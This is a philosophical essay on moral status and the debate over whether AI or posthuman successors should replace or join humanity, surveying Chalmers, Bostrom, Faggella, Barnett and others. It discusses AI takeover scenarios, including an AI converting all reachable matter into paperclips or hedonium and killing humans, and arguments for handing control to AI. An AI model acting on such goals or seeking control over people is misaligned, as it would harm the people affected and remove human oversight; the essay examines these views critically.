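A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher Chalmers tests what this requires with a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or five "zombies", which are as much like humans as possible but have no experiences. Chalmers would save the human, and is fairly confident about it.

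He is much less sure about a choice between saving one conscious chicken and saving a planet of zombies. In practice he would let the chicken die, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. If there is a one in a thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens, he thinks it reasonable to save a thousand zombies rather than one chicken.

Chalmers's other test case is the "Vulcan", who consciously perceives, thinks and pursues goals but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human. If he is right, a being can have moral status without being capable of pleasure or suffering, which many philosophers have denied.

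Chalmers supports his verdict by imagining people with extremely faint feelings. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is odd that losing the last trace of feeling should make such a difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than people who feel things intensely, which he finds monstrous too. This is a good argument, but someone could use it against his own view. If consciousness also comes in degrees, it is just as odd that losing the last trace of consciousness should make such a difference.

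Some philosophers say that Vulcans don't matter because they don't want anything. On this view, wanting something involves feeling pleased when we get it. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and argue that each can occur without the other. A Vulcan who thinks science is important and works hard to advance it certainly seems to want something.

But a zombie might have goals in that sense too. Chalmers's intuition is that such desires are enough for moral status only in a conscious creature, though he says his views on zombies are unsettled. Others may think desire or agency is enough without consciousness. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that if a thin kind of desire is enough, some AI systems may already have moral standing.

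The main views differ on three imaginary beings. One is a blob that lives on the ocean floor and occasionally experiences brightness, much like the creature in Lee's example. The philosopher Declan Smithies uses the blob to object to Chalmers.

| What moral status requires | Vulcan | Blob | Zombie with goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conscious experience | Has it | Has it | Lacks it |
| Capacity for conscious pleasure or pain | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
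| Conscious states that motivate | Has it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| Desires or goals, conscious or not | Has it | Lacks it | Has it |

Chalmers isn't sure about the blob. He tentatively suggests that any conscious being has some moral status, and that any being that can consciously think has full status. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so consciousness allows knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires to be valuable for someone.

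Kammerer, in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, defends his earlier argument that consciousness probably has no moral significance. *It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* imagines Alice and Bob, who both believe that everything is physical and know what a certain computer does. Alice calls it conscious and Bob doesn't. The essay argues that they disagree only about what the word "conscious" refers to, and that such a disagreement can't settle whether the computer has moral standing. That may be right if physicalism is true. But we would still need to explain why a woman of forty matters and a weather model doesn't, and the most obvious explanation other than consciousness is that she has desires.

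Moral status is also different from well-being. The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests that Vulcans could matter even if their lives contain nothing that is good or bad in itself. Their lives might still be worse for them than the lives they could have had, in which case we would have strong reasons to give them the capacity for feeling.

Suppose the newcomers in Wider replacement are Vulcans, who feel no pleasure. On Chalmers's view, killing them would be about as bad as killing humans. But if well-being consists only of pleasure, they have none, and on the total view the replacement would be a disaster. If achievement and knowledge also count, Vulcans could have very good lives. The value of range also depends on what makes experiences good, because Livermore counts variety only among good experiences. If only pleasant experiences are good, Vulcans would add nothing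 to that value, however many kinds there were.

### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose creating artificial successors in case humanity can't be saved. They mainly have in mind slow disasters, such as runaway climate change, that would leave time to prepare. They think the successors should ideally be conscious. But they doubt that anyone will soon know how to build conscious machines, so they also consider humanoid robots that only behave as if they were conscious.

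Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother asks a robot to learn her sick daughter's manner and attitudes so that it can take the girl's place if she dies. They suggest that robots could do this for many people, with a machine-learning system choosing which human traits to pass on.

Lavazza and Vilaça accept that non-conscious robots would preserve only part of the value of a world with conscious humans. But the robots could keep adding to knowledge and might behave very well towards one another. They might also restart life from chemical components, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until there were conscious beings again. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that the robots could have an "intermediate" kind of value, which is more than instrumental but less than the final value of conscious beings.

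In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) calls the proposal an "insurance policy". He worries that the money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction, but he agrees that it would be irresponsible to ignore the possibility of failure. He mainly objects that what the policy preserves may not be worth much.

Erler thinks few people would want many extra years of life if they had to spend them like a sleepwalker, unaware of what they were doing. This holds even if they might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge in that time, or finish a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He then imagines a world in which systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer. He doubts that such a world would contain much value.

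The sleepwalker case may show only that we wouldn't enjoy that life, and people can value things they will never enjoy, such as a cure that arrives after their death. The AlphaZero case is harder to dismiss, because nobody will ever benefit from the discoveries. The robots' good behaviour has the same problem. When Klara gives up one of her parts in the novel, she is trying to help a sick girl, but if one unconscious robot gives up a part for another, nobody may be better off.

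Restarting conscious life is a much better reason to build the robots, but it makes them valuable mainly as a means. Their value would be roughly that of the lives that follow, multiplied by the chance that the robots succeed. In *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça reply to Erler that the successors would still be worth creating, though not in order to hasten our extinction. They think the proposal is compatible with trying to avoid extinction first.

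### A one-in-ten chance that somebody is there

Suppose we are 10 per cent confident that minds of a certain design are conscious. On the expected value principle, which Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, considers as a rule for such cases, we multiply the probability that a being is conscious by the moral value it would have if it were. If each new mind would have as good a life as a human, 80 billion of them count for as much as

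0.1 × 80 billion = 8 billion people.

So if nothing else matters, we should be indifferent between these minds and the eight billion people alive today. But choosing the new minds would have a 90 per cent chance of leaving a world with nobody in it.

Because the minds share a design, probably either all 80 billion are conscious or none are. If each instead had its own independent 10 per cent chance of being conscious, the number of conscious minds would almost certainly be within half a million of eight billion. The expected number is eight billion in both cases, but only the shared design creates a serious risk that none are conscious.

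Most people would refuse to swap a certain million pounds for a one-in-ten chance of ten million. The usual explanation is that the first million improves your life more than the tenth does. Someone who holds the total view can't use this explanation for conscious lives, because on that view the 80-billionth good life adds as much value as the first. To refuse a similar swap with lives, she would have to give extra weight to avoiding risk itself.

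One way to allow for a dislike of risk is to square the probability of success before multiplying, so that a 10 per cent chance counts as 1 per cent. The 80 billion minds would then count as only 800 million people, and it would take 800 billion minds to balance the eight billion. This rule is arbitrary, but it shows how much a moderate dislike of risk can change the answer.

In a study of animals that may or may not be sentient, the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined three kinds of risk aversion: aversion to the worst outcomes, to efforts that turn out to make no difference, and to relying on very uncertain probabilities. The first further strengthens the case for helping huge numbers of animals such as shrimps, because the worst outcome is that they are sentient and suffering. The other two tend to favour helping humans and large animals.

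All three seem to favour keeping the eight billion people over exchanging them for 80 billion new minds. If we set aside the possibility that the new minds would suffer, the worst outcome is an empty world, in which creating them has achieved nothing. The figure of 10 per cent is also little more than a guess. At 1 per cent, the new minds would count as 800 million people, and at 30 per cent, as 24 billion.

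Sebo also considers a precautionary principle, which requires us to treat beings as sentient when we aren't sure. That is sensible when we are deciding whether to do something that might hurt them, but the cautious choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. If we applied the principle to the exchange, we would have to treat all 80 billion new minds as conscious, and they would outnumber the existing people ten to one. A rule meant to prevent cruelty would then lead us to give up eight billion people who are certainly conscious for minds that probably aren't.

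A utilitarian might reply that always refusing gambles like this could lose a great deal of value over the long run, since one in ten should pay off. That argument is reasonable for small, independent gambles that people can repeat, but much less convincing when a single loss could leave nobody to try again.

The gamble is also much more attractive as insurance. If humans are certain to die out anyway, creating the 80 billion takes no human lives, and a 10 per cent chance of conscious successors may be better than none. The main reason to hesitate is that the new minds might be conscious and miserable.

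### Becoming the new minds

So far we have assumed that the new minds would be other people. If existing people could become new kinds of mind, preserving lives would conflict much less with widening the range of minds. The woman of forty could keep her remaining years, and perhaps gain many more, while adding to the range herself.

Whether this is possible depends on what makes someone the same person over time. One popular answer is psychological continuity, a chain of connections between a person's mental states at different times. A man of seventy remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being ten. Even if he has now forgotten his childhood, the chain links him to the boy. Erler points out that this continuity doesn't require an unbroken stream of consciousness, which humans don't have anyway.

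Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about psychological connections, such as memory and character, and not about identity itself. In his best-known case, a surgeon divides a person's brain and puts each half into a new body. If each half is enough to preserve her memories and character, two people wake up, and both seem to remember her life.

They can't both be her, because they are two different people who could go on to live in different cities. It would be arbitrary to say that one of them is her and the other isn't. So it seems that neither is, and she no longer exists. But if only one half had survived the operation, we would say that she had survived. Her relation to that person would be the same as her relation to each of the two, and it is hard to believe that a second successful transplant could be as bad for her as dying. Parfit concluded that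 she has what matters in survival even though nobody afterwards is identical to her.

If Parfit is right, people can reasonably want to become posthuman without first proving that the posthuman would be numerically the same person. What matters can also come in degrees, because memories and intentions can fade. Someone who thinks that we are living organisms, or that identity matters in itself, will reject this argument.

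In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) imagines transforming an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, into the composer Joseph Haydn. Even if Haydn has the better life, Bloggs might not benefit, because he would have to lose his memories, goals and personality. Someone who became posthuman could keep these and gain new abilities. This develops Bostrom's earlier point that adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them.

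According to Bostrom, the case for survival is strongest when the person:

- gains new capacities without losing old ones, and can still use the old ones from time to time
- changes gradually, and freely chooses each step
- keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships
- can make sense of the change as part of her own life story.

He doesn't think all these conditions are necessary, because we don't demand as much of migration or religious conversion.

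The bioethicist Walter Glannon objects that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because memories and plans don't last that long. Bostrom replies that people can already imagine projects that would take centuries, and that technology might improve their memories. He adds that, by Glannon's reasoning, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up.

Erler suggests that if everyone changed in this way, humanity could become extinct while its members survived as part of a posthuman species. He calls this extinction "benign". It would answer the main complaint about Wider replacement, since nobody would lose the rest of their life, though someone who values humanity as a species might still object.

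### How much of a person would be left?

The changes that add most to the range of minds are the ones people are least likely to survive. McMahan's idea of discounting a future by the strength of someone's ties to it shows why. Suppose the woman of forty can expect a human future worth 400, and her ties to it have a strength of 0.7. Her present interest in that future is 280. If she could have a posthuman future worth 4,000, but the strength of her ties to it was only 0.05, her present interest in it would be 200. On this account she would be right to stay human, even though the posthuman future would be worth ten times as much.

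Changing gradually helps less than we might expect. Suppose she takes thirty steps, each of which preserves nine-tenths of her remaining connections to her original self. Every step looks safe and the chain of continuity never breaks, but by the end she has only about 4 per cent of the connections she started with (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Parfit thought that continuity and direct connections both matter, but that direct connections matter more.

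Bostrom can point out that children also change enormously, and we don't think growing up is bad for them. But a child who never grew up would miss most of the good things in a human life. The woman already has a life that she values and can continue, so she has much more to lose than a child does.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects changes that would take people far beyond present human abilities. He argues that if we fully understood what they involved, we would prefer to stay much as we are. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, raises the further problem that radical enhancement would change the values we later use to judge it. A posthuman delighted with the result might be judging it by standards that her human self would have rejected.

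Blackford thinks we may have to choose based on our present values, which include some openness to change, and he sees some reason to go slowly. Going slowly would give people a chance to stop, but each step might appeal to the people taking it and still lead to a result that would have horrified those who took the first.

Uploading someone to a computer could preserve her memories and character very accurately, but not her brain. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that an accurate emulation of a human brain could be conscious, and that it could count as survival, much like waking up from a coma. Survival is more controversial here than in Parfit's case, where half of the original brain is still alive.

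Suppose a machine scans the woman's brain without harming her and creates a conscious upload with all her memories. If a technician then offered to kill her painlessly because she had already survived as the upload, she would probably be alarmed. Someone who agrees with Parfit can say that her alarm is mistaken, since the upload preserves nearly everything that matters. But if her alarm is justified, the same problem arises when the scan destroys her brain, and destructively uploading eight billion people would be a kind of Like-for-like replacement.

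Asking the uploads wouldn't settle whether the original people had survived, because each upload would remember lying down in the scanner and feel sure of having woken up either way. Even if we were 90 per cent confident that people survive uploading, there would still be a 10 per cent chance that uploading everyone had killed them all.

The successors that Lavazza and Vilaça describe have an even weaker claim to be us. They propose giving an artificial system human dispositions and, in some cases, a particular person's recorded memories, rather than uploading the contents of a mind. A robot that had learned everything about a girl could comfort her parents, but she would have no more reason to expect to wake up as the robot than as an actor who played her very well.

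Erler considers whether we could be psychologically continuous with an unconscious machine. If beliefs and memories depend only on how a system functions, perhaps a person could survive as what he calls an "AI zombie". He thinks this is coherent but not fully persuasive, and few people would want to survive without consciousness anyway. If new minds are meant to let existing people go on living, they will probably need to be both conscious and continuous with those people.

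### People who say no

Even if the change preserved everything that mattered, some people would refuse it. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs who is deeply committed to his wife, who very much wants him not to become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him overall, even if it gave him better health and a deeper understanding of the world. Bostrom thinks such cases are unusual, but if only 1 per cent of the eight billion people alive today refused for any reason, that would be 80 million people, and babies would be unable to consent at all.

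Forcing these people to change would violate the condition that each step be freely chosen, and killing them would face the original objection to replacement. If they remained human and had children, humanity wouldn't become extinct. Humanity could end without force only if they and all their human descendants eventually chose to change or to have no children.

There might also be too few places for everyone who said yes. Lavazza and Vilaça think it unlikely that people could build billions of sophisticated robots, and they ask whether the young should have priority and whether criminals should be left out. If there were room for only one billion people, the other seven billion would face the same future as they would without the technology.

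## How has the dispute been argued over artificial successors?

Lavazza and Vilaça proposed artificial successors in case humanity can't be saved. Other people think AI systems should inherit the future even if humanity could survive. Some expect the systems to be better than us, more numerous or more varied. Others think succession is inevitable, or that favouring humans is arbitrary. These premises support different futures, and few support killing anyone.

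### A symposium on worthy successors

In September 2025 the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel, a journalist who attended, calls people who want this "AI successionists" in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that shape US AI policy.

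Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. The guest list shows that some well-placed people are interested, but not how many of their colleagues agree. A former congressman wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

The guests also wanted different things. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI, and expected only a select group to do so. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. That is a very limited form of survival, since a library that outlasted us would also preserve human writing, though it couldn't add to it.

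In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the label hides how many people want our species to be replaced. Many who reject AI successionism still want posthumans to take over, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of existing people. On the preservation view, this difference matters a great deal to those who would be transformed, but it doesn't help anyone left out of the biologist's select group.

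### Children, descendants and bootloaders

Earlier advocates described intelligent machines as our children. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves on their own. Humans would benefit from their work for a while, then fade away like aged parents. He also imagined a robot surgeon transferring a person's mind into a machine a little at a time, so some people might join the machines. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in a 1994 essay whether robots would inherit the Earth, and answered "Yes, but they will be our children." He hoped people would live much longer by replacing worn-out parts of their bodies and brains, and neither he nor Moravec was asking anyone to die for the machines.

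The economist Robin Hanson takes the comparison literally in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals living alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He defines a descendant, in a general Darwinian sense, as a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, which makes a novel a descendant of its author. AI systems are inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can, so Hanson thinks they are descendants too, and especially worthy ones.

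Even if evolved creatures do indulge their descendants, it doesn't follow that we ought to. A reader of the blog replied that people rarely care about descendants as such, but are attached to particular human beings and to humanity in general. Hanson's own criteria for which descendants to indulge also limit which successors he can accept. One is that they do little harm to other descendants, which counts against any AI that would kill human children, since they are our descendants too. Another is that they inherit many of our features, which favours descendants who resemble us over those who would widen the range of minds.

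Other technologists talk as if succession were inevitable. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that humanity can either merge with machines or be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands control to a larger program. Altman has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them".

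Elon Musk used the same image in October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took him to be endorsing replacement. But the goal he literally stated could also be met in Addition, where superintelligence reaches the stars and humans are still here.

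Even if succession is inevitable, that is no more reason to welcome it than it would be to welcome an early death. If succession is only likely, people who think it would be bad have a reason to try to prevent it. Inevitability is a better reason to prepare. If other minds will take over no matter what we do, it makes sense to care what they are like.

### Better minds and more varied minds

At the symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and experience bliss and forms of value beyond our imagination, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Carrying the flame further suggests more experience, bliss suggests better experience, and new forms of value suggest a wider range. But AI could spread consciousness without replacing humanity. To argue for replacement, Faggella needs to add that humans would get in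 the way, perhaps by using resources or keeping control.

Control seems to be central for Faggella. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he describes a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future instead of humanity. People could hand over control and still live out their lives. Critics have started calling plans to let AI take charge "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all. None of the five futures specifies who is in charge. If the new minds governed in Addition, that future could satisfy Faggella but would alarm Mowshowitz.

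Anyone who wants humanity to give way to a more valuable successor has to explain what the successor should have more of. Many technologists suggest complexity, but the standard mathematical definitions give absurd results. One of them measures the complexity of a text by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. By this measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Tolstoy, because no program can produce the random letters without listing them. Faggella prefers his own term, "potentia", which means roughly all the powers that help a living thing to persist. This doesn't reward gibberish, but it also doesn't explain why those powers would be good in a miserable being.

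The cosmologist Martin Rees comes closest to the range view. In an interview excerpted by The Marginalian (2017), he suggested that we might make a post-human intelligence ourselves, and hoped that our successors would understand the world better. He appeared on Faggella's podcast in 2025, and Faggella's *Martin Rees* summarises his view as that the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a "vastly more diverse and potent future", not losing our species. If the summary is accurate, Rees ranks range and power above the survival of the species, though he could still object to killing any of the eight billion people alive today.

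In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some beings might deserve priority over humans, as a human does over a frog. They might if they had much more of something that already matters, such as happiness. But even if artificial minds deserved priority over us in an emergency, that wouldn't justify replacing us with them. Most people would save a drowning child before a drowning frog, but would still object to exterminating frogs and replacing them with children.

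### Barnett's case for impartiality

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI policy, gives the clearest argument from impartiality. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he starts from the premises that future AI systems will probably matter morally and that it is arbitrary to discriminate against them because they run on silicon or learned their abilities through training. He concludes that preserving the human species shouldn't be the first priority of AI policy.

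Barnett writes that it would be "a devastating tragedy" if everyone died, and that he doesn't want anyone to be forcibly replaced. But he argues that human extinction caused by AI would not destroy all future value, because a civilisation of AI systems could continue. This affects how much we should give up to make extinction slightly less likely. Even a tiny reduction in the risk could justify enormous sacrifices now if everything valuable in the next billion years depends on humans, but those sacrifices are much harder to justify if AI systems could produce similar value without us.

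The sacrifice he has in mind is a pause in AI development, which he thinks could contribute to about a billion premature deaths if it delayed medical advances by a decade. That seems high. Bostrom cited a rate of 150,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 550 million in a decade, and AI couldn't prevent all of them. If it could, and we count only existing people and treat each death equally, a ten-year pause would be justified only if it lowered the chance that AI kills all eight billion by more than about 7 percentage points (550 million ÷ 8 billion). Someone who also values trillions of future humans would accept the pause for a far smaller reduction. Concern for people already alive can therefore be a reason to develop AI faster, even though concern for the species is a reason to delay.

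One commenter objected that Barnett seems to use the moral importance of AI as a reason to press on despite the risk of extinction, which sounds like accepting that better or more numerous minds can make up for our deaths. Barnett can answer that his medical argument is about saving existing people, but that answer works only if the risk is small enough. If pressing on would kill more existing people than it saved, only the value of the new minds could justify it.

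Another commenter suggested that most of the well-being in the future might not belong to AI systems. An impartial utilitarian might prefer "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most well-being from a given amount of matter and energy. A universe full of it could have almost no variety, so Barnett's impartiality, like the total view, doesn't by itself favour a wide range of minds.

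The same discussion includes results from a survey of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. About 47 per cent of respondents disagreed that most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, while 22 per cent agreed. Among respondents who considered AI risk a top priority, 37 per cent agreed and 30 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed don't necessarily favour replacing humans, since they may have agreed only because there could be so many digital minds.

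### The case for human descendants

Nina Panickssery rejects succession even when the successors would be good. In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), she imagines chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas gradually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks replacing humans with AI would be like this, and quite different from chimps evolving into humans.

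Some of our discomfort may come from the llamas sterilising the chimps. If the chimps instead lost interest in having young, the case would be very close to Gradual succession, and anyone who still minded would probably care about descent. Hanson cares about descent too, so he and Panickssery mainly disagree about what counts as a descendant. Hanson thinks that inheriting our culture is enough, while Panickssery wants the future to belong to "our actual descendants", even if they spread through space more slowly and the total amount of good is smaller. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, though, she thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

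Samuel's objection is closer to Bernard Williams's. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. Like his argument, hers can't establish which future is better from an impartial standpoint. It also doesn't restrain the companies building AI, because their founders could say that their projects are valuable to them.

Another objection is that advocates of succession leave out too much of what we value. Imagine someone offers to replace your local wood with plastic trees. You say you like the greenery, the birdsong and the smell, and he promises more of all three. You would probably still refuse, because no list includes everything you value about the wood. Similarly, a designer who built minds with more intelligence, happiness and love than we have might lose something in human life that nobody had thought to list.

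That is a strong reason to distrust short lists, but it doesn't rule out every improvement. The new wood could be alive, with taller trees and more species than the old one. Many people would be delighted to have such a wood somewhere but would not want it to replace every wood on Earth. Applied to minds, this reaction supports Addition.

In a recorded debate in November 2024, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram pressed Eliezer Yudkowsky on why it would matter if human minds gave way to other computations. Wolfram raised the question because he believes that nearly all processes in nature that aren't obviously simple carry out equally sophisticated computations. Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, wants the future to contain conscious beings who enjoy their lives and care about one another, but he doesn't insist that they be biologically human.

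If Wolfram is right about computation, turbulent air is as computationally sophisticated as a human brain. Hardly anyone thinks a storm could make up for a person's death, so computational sophistication would be a poor guide to value. Someone who shares Wolfram's outlook could reply that no ranking of storms and people is built into the universe, but Yudkowsky can accept that, as Williams did.

The biologist Michael Levin, who has helped to build small living machines from frog cells, expects people to share the world with cyborgs, engineered organisms, AI systems and mixtures of these. He wants neither a purely human future nor one without us, and he wants us to get better at recognising and caring about unfamiliar minds. His hopes draw on both range and impartiality, and point to Addition, with some humans choosing to change.

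### Would a greater intelligence get bored?

Some advocates think we don't need to plan for a varied future, because any sufficiently intelligent AI would create one. Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous online writer who favours faster AI progress, defended this claim in Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* (2026). He put the chance of a future without biological humans at about 30 per cent, but the chance of a universe without value at close to zero.

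Their main example was an AI that fills the universe with tiny paperclips. Lumpenspace agrees that this would be worthless, but he thinks it won't happen because a mind capable of overpowering humanity would find paperclips boring. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who puts the chance of AI wiping us out by 2050 at about 50%, defends the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. He asks where the boredom would come from if nobody built it into the system.

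Lumpenspace's first answer compares animals. From ants to mice, cats and people, goals become more varied and easier to change, and somewhere around primates or crows, animals may begin to examine their own goals. The pattern is real, but all these animals evolved, and evolution gave them many needs at once. A cat has to find food, avoid danger and look after kittens. An engineer could instead give a machine one goal and train it to get better at pursuing it.

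People's boredom with repetition may be a separate trait rather than a result of intelligence. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. Such a mind could still be highly intelligent in how it protected that experience from interruption.

Lumpenspace also says that we can't predict how a superintelligence would think, so it is hard to see how he can be sure what would bore it. Shapira makes a similar kind of prediction when he compares AI to a chess champion, whom we expect to win although we can't foresee his moves. But we know the champion wants to win, whereas they disagree about whether a superintelligence would want variety.

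In his second answer, he concedes that an AI could have a dull goal, but thinks it would lose to rivals that wanted intelligence for its own sake. Shapira replies that an AI that wanted only copies of itself would also need intelligence, as a means. It could have clever guards at the edge of its territory and researchers working on better weapons, while the interior filled up with simple copies. It might have an advantage, because it wouldn't use resources to gain knowledge that didn't help it win.

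Lumpenspace answers that in nature, means become ends. Humans have sex for pleasure and use contraception, although sex evolved for reproduction. He also thinks that improving yourself changes what you want. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI's goals would stay fixed. Shapira points out that somebody who wanted only an expensive mansion would improve his business skills and go on wanting the mansion, but an AI that rewrote itself repeatedly might well make mistakes. Still, the goals of different AIs needn't become more varied as they change, since every surviving AI could end up wanting intelligence above all.

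Interesting goals also don't require many kinds of mind. Suppose that designing a new kind of mind takes 1,000 units of resources, making each copy takes 1 unit, and an AI has 10,000 units. It could make 9,000 minds of one design, or 1,000 minds spread across nine designs. However fascinating the problem it is working on, if it just wants to get its work done, it should choose the nine designs only if a mind in the mixed group would do, on average, more than nine times as much work as a mind in the uniform group.

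An AI would have some practical reasons to make different minds. Variety can protect against shocks, as Livermore noted, and different designs might suit different jobs. Distance could add variety without anyone planning it, because a colony 100 light years away would wait 200 years for a reply and might slowly develop differently. But these reasons justify only as much variety as is useful, and they apply equally to unconscious machines. So intelligence alone probably won't produce a wide range of minds, and anyone who wants one has reason to care what goals AI systems have.

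### What evidence about AI could settle

Shapira and Lumpenspace mostly disagree about what AI would do. Both think a universe of paperclips would be worthless. Shapira could accept heirs without human genes, such as digital versions of people, though he worries that those who welcome such heirs end up endorsing whatever takes over. If he learned that AI would create many kinds of happy, conscious minds, he would have much less to object to.

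He would still object to the killing. When Shapira described an AI that might kill everyone in pursuit of something interesting, Lumpenspace replied that our remote ancestors would have been horrified by a modern city, and agreed that an outcome could be fine even if we would think it bad. The comparison is weak because an *Australopithecus* terrified by a museum would have misunderstood what a museum is, while a person can object to being killed without misunderstanding anything.

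Panickssery and Barnett disagree about values. Even if both accepted that the successors would be conscious, kind and happy, and that nobody would have to die early, she would still want our descendants to have the future, and he would still see no reason to give the human species priority. If the successors had no experiences, much of the case for them would fail, although Barnett allows that their preferences might matter anyway.

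Faggella's interview with Rees is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Researchers might one day find out whether AI systems are conscious, but a finding that they are wouldn't show that we should step aside for them, because humans are conscious too.

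## Can both values be honoured, and which should give way?

Most of the dispute disappears if humanity can carry on while new kinds of mind live alongside it, as in Addition. People on either side could welcome that future if there were enough resources for everyone, which would depend on how many new minds there are and what they need.

### Minds that get more from everything

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a case that makes sharing difficult, in which digital minds turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. They call such a mind a "super-beneficiary". It resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from each sacrifice people make for it than they lose.

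Digital minds might be super-beneficiaries because they are cheap to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. They might also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Or they might be happier. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave us stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance when designing digital minds.

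They compare three policies:

- A: humans get all the resources
- B: super-beneficiaries get all the resources
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways of dividing resources: all to humans (A), all to digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do (B), or 99.99 per cent to those digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans (C). It estimates that C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B on the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being, and may be more than 90 per cent as good as A from an ordinary human perspective.

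On the total view, C loses so little value because twice the resources can support twice as many good lives, which are together worth twice as much. Giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources therefore loses about a ten-thousandth of the value. Humans can benefit from only so much, and there may be a great deal to share. If advanced technology provided a million times the resources humanity uses today, C would give humans a hundred times what they use now.

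The 90 per cent figure is less certain, because it depends on how quickly extra wealth stops helping people. If hardly anyone could use more than a hundred times today's wealth, C would be nearly as good for humans as A. But if every tenfold increase helped equally, A would bring six such increases and C only two, so humans would gain a third as much from C as from A. C would still be much better for them than B, in which they die out.

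None of the three policies aims at a wide range of minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at producing well-being. The total view favours vast numbers of tiny minds if well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, and a few giant minds if it grows faster. In both cases every super-beneficiary could have the same design.

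Adding a wider range of minds takes few resources if each kind needs only a modest population. A thousand new kinds with a million members each would make a billion minds. If each mind used as much as a person does today, together they would need about an eight-hundredth of the human share under C. People could add them to the bargain while taking almost nothing from anyone.

### A galaxy set aside for humans

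Bostrom described a more extreme bargain in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The mathematician Häggström calls it an "astonishing compromise" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). If hedonistic utilitarianism were the true morality and a superintelligent AI acted on it, the AI would turn all the matter it could reach into hedonium, to produce as much pleasure as possible. We would all die, because human brains are an inefficient source of pleasure.

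Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans, other animals and the posthumans they might become. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be available for hedonium. He thinks someone who makes this choice can still place great weight on morality.

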